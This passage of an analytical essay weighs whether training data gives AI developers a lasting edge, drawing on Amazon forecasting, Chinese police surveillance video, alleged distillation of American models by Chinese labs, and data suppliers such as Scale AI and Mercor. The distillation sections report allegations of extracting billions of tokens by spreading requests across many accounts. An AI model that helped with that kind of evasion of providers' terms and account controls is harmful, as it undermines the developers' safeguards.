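If this holds generally, a shop with a small catalogue that has sold the same kettle for as long as Amazon can forecast the kettle's sales about as well. But Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and the study covers one task at one company. The flat result may also depend on how well Amazon's system could apply what it learned from one product to another. Forecasting sales of a kettle is also very different from answering a search query that nobody has typed before. Judge Mehta thought the difference in user data between Google and Bing mattered enough to order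 Google to share some of its data.

### Data from the Chinese police

The best evidence that privileged data helps companies comes from facial recognition in China. Police forces there buy software from private firms, and a firm that wins a contract often gets access to the force's surveillance video. The state also holds identity photographs labelled with names, on a scale no private company could match.

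Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether this access led the firms to make more software for commercial customers. They collected information on firms in the industry and their public security contracts, and counted the new software products each firm released.

A government contract also brings money, reputation and connections, any of which could help a firm develop products. To separate the effect of data from these other benefits, Beraja and colleagues measured how much surveillance video each police agency could collect. They then compared how firms changed after winning contracts with data-rich agencies and with data-poor ones. Both groups gained money and prestige, but only the firms with data-rich agencies received a large amount of video. After winning their contracts, those firms developed substantially more commercial software.

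The method is convincing because another explanation would have to apply only to contracts with well-equipped police. One such explanation is that an agency with many cameras might also be a more demanding customer. The researchers measured the capacity to collect video rather than the data actually shared. They also counted new products, which doesn't show how accurate those products were.

The two economic studies are compatible because a shop can gather a sales history by opening for business, but no firm can make its own version of the police's records. The advantage from the police video also came from a government decision, and the same government could give the video to a competitor.

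### How an advantage leaks

A company can lose its lead in data without anyone copying the data. OpenAI lets anyone download Whisper, so a start-up can train its own model on Whisper's pseudo-labels instead of collecting transcripts. That model will inherit some of Whisper's mistakes, but the start-up gets most of the benefit of OpenAI's 680,000 hours of audio for the cost of running Whisper.

Even a search engine's click data can reach a competitor. In 2011 Google told the news site Search Engine Land that it had planted unrelated results for about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag". Within weeks Microsoft's Bing showed the same results for seven to nine of them. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of customers who had agreed to share their browsing, and that this was one signal among many.

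The current dispute is about distillation of language models. American developers sell access to their models, and a customer could use every answer as a label to train a competing model. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to copy leading American models.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic'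 distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The Trump administration has also claimed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 distilled Anthropic's Fable, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

The alleged copying involved billions of tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained one model, but about as many as the 4.3 billion in the largest set of examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 4.3 billion would cost about $108,000. Copying on that scale could have shaped the last stages of training, where a thousand good solutions can make a clear difference, but it is far too small to have replaced pretraining. The total doesn't show how much of any model's skill came from the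 copied tokens.

DeepSeek has said publicly that it picked up OpenAI's answers from the web by accident. China's commerce ministry responded in July 2026 by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models, which isn't a denial (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). The two practices may also differ legally, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid much of it.

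OODA Loop's *U.S. agencies say top Chinese AI companies systematically copied American models* notes that distillation is widespread in the industry. Developers rely mainly on their terms of service to prevent it, because American copyright requires a human author and a model's answer may not have one. Those terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country that signed up under a false name. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but they can't stop selling answers without giving up their business.

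### Suppliers with many customers

Data also passes between rivals through the companies that make it. Meta paid $14 billion for its 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Until then OpenAI, xAI and Google had been major partners of Scale, according to Hovde, and many in the industry regarded the deal as close to a takeover. Google, a large customer, planned to leave because Scale might reveal Google's strategy and methods to Meta, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

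The stake did not meet all of Meta's own needs, because Meta was still buying from Mercor until the breach of March 2026.

Suppliers often sell the same product more than once. Huxiu reports that suppliers design some datasets with one developer for its exclusive use and sell others to several developers, who share the cost of the experts who made them. An exclusive training environment sells for four to five times as much as a shared one, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), which argues for controls on such sales. Dagher takes the higher price as a sign of how much of an advantage exclusive data gives. But a supplier that gives up four other sales would have to charge about that much just to earn the same, so the price alone doesn't show how large the advantage is.

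### American suppliers and Chinese developers

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) explains that the estimate covers labelling of every kind and came from two entrepreneurs, who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If the estimate is right, the six spend an average of about $83 million each, roughly a twelfth of what Hovde estimated for each leading American developer in 2025. The figure leaves out data they buy in China or make themselves.

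Other reports describe what some of the money bought. On 11 November ChinaTalk, a newsletter, named nine suppliers, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, though its evidence was stronger for some than for others. It had seen data indicating that Mercor sold environments for training models in software engineering to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments played a large part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But Huxiu's sources say that Moonshot rarely buys data from outside.

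Mercor tested how much such material can improve a model. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's models. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor was measuring the value of its own product, and it chose both sets of tasks. The gain is still large for fewer than 2,000 examples, and any customer that bought them could expect a similar one.

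Almost no American law covers these sales. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which dates from April 2025, stops companies from selling Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to Chinese buyers, but it applies only to personal data. Dagher proposes that the president extend it by executive order. Suppliers could then no longer sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owned any other customer and what that customer planned to train. The rule would not cover data that anyone can download, partly because American law protects the free movement of information.

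Dagher expects the objection that data is easy to move. He replies that a few suppliers serve a few well-known customers, so the authorities could watch them, and that existing whistleblower rewards would encourage the industry's many contractors to report violations. A ban could make buying data slower and more expensive, but it could do nothing about data that Chinese developers already have.

Congress has so far investigated and applied pressure. Representative Michael McCaul said that suppliers must stop working for China if they want US government contracts. One of these suppliers earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, according to *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily, 2026), a Chinese state-media article that treats the demand as a sign of weakness. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select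 Committee on the CCP jointly concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American companies help supply the training data. They also recommended penalties for illicit extraction.

The trade may still be growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

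### China's support for annotation

China treats annotation as an industry to develop. In 2024 its National Data Administration chose seven cities, including Chengdu and Hefei, as annotation bases. A government plan published in January 2025 set a target of more than 20% growth a year until 2027. Hovde reports that annotation companies can often get low-interest loans and cheap offices. Some American suppliers run labelling operations in China to serve customers there.

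These policies respond to real shortages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. The 1.3% figure probably understates how much Chinese text exists, because people write a great deal inside apps that web crawlers can't read. Making expert data is a separate problem. Dagher quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Dagher also quotes the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's.

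By November, Huxiu was reporting a boom among Chinese suppliers. UniPat, which was less than a year old, was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all increased their outside purchases, and the Chinese market was six months to a year behind the American one. An American ban would give these suppliers more customers.

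China could also gain data from its factories. Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, told a US government commission that cheap open models and China's strength in manufacturing reinforce each other. The models make it easier to put AI into factories and warehouses, where it could draw on sensor readings. This is Ng's loop applied to a whole country, but the loop is incomplete. A factory can run an open model on its own computers and send nothing back to the developer. A sensor reading also becomes a labelled example only when somebody records the result that matters, such as whether the finished part failed inspection.

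### Data, chips and talent

Chips are the clearest national advantage in AI. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. In testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Chan named access to large-scale computing and to capital as the main constraints on Chinese developers, and did not list data.

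A government can restrict chips more easily than data because two companies can't use the same chip at the same time. Buyers also need more chips every year, so a seller keeps some power over them. A dataset can serve any number of companies, and once a developer has a copy, the seller can't take it back. Chip controls have weaknesses too. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as undecided about whether to bargain over its controls or enforce them robustly.

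Data and chips can partly replace each other. Suppliers use leading models to write tasks and judge attempts at them, and Mercor spends more on running models than on its employees, Dagher reports. A developer short of chips can save computing by training on answers produced on somebody else's chips. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to American ones with much less computing.

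Talent is harder to separate from data than Ng's list suggests. According to one of Huxiu's sources, nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. A company that copies a rival's tasks doesn't get the people who know which tasks a model needs next.

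### Decisive or replaceable

Dagher makes the strongest case that data is decisive. Public text is available to everyone, but the data that trains AI agents is custom-made, expensive and concentrated in a few American companies. By one count, four of them hold more than 75% of the market. Poor data is worse than none, because the model learns the wrong things and the developer has to discard the training run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* cites an Epoch AI estimate that developers will have used all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. After that, private data should matter more.

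Palazzolo, a journalist at The Information, takes the other side, calling labelling companies important but "not absolutely crucial" because customers have cut their spending on them from time to time. Prices in China support this view. Huxiu quotes a training team as saying that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to make a model quite good in a specialised field, and reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for an example that records a user's actions. Ten thousand such examples would cost 10 to 30 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million), a serious expense for a start-up but a minor one for a company that trains large models.

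The closest available test is to compare Chinese and American developers. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, even though Lambert found almost no data industry in China. If domestically produced data were decisive, the gap should be much larger. But Chinese developers also bought American data and, if the accusations are true, copied answers from American models, so the comparison shows that a country can manage without its own data industry while it has access to another country's.

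Seven months is less than the one or two years that Ng allowed for copying software alone. The data barrier he described has been weak for general language models, because their makers sell access to the models' answers and share data suppliers. It is much stronger where the labels are a by-product of something only one organisation does, and where the finished product reveals little about them. No supplier can recreate the police video in Beraja and colleagues' study, or a hospital's record of what happened to its patients over the past ten years.
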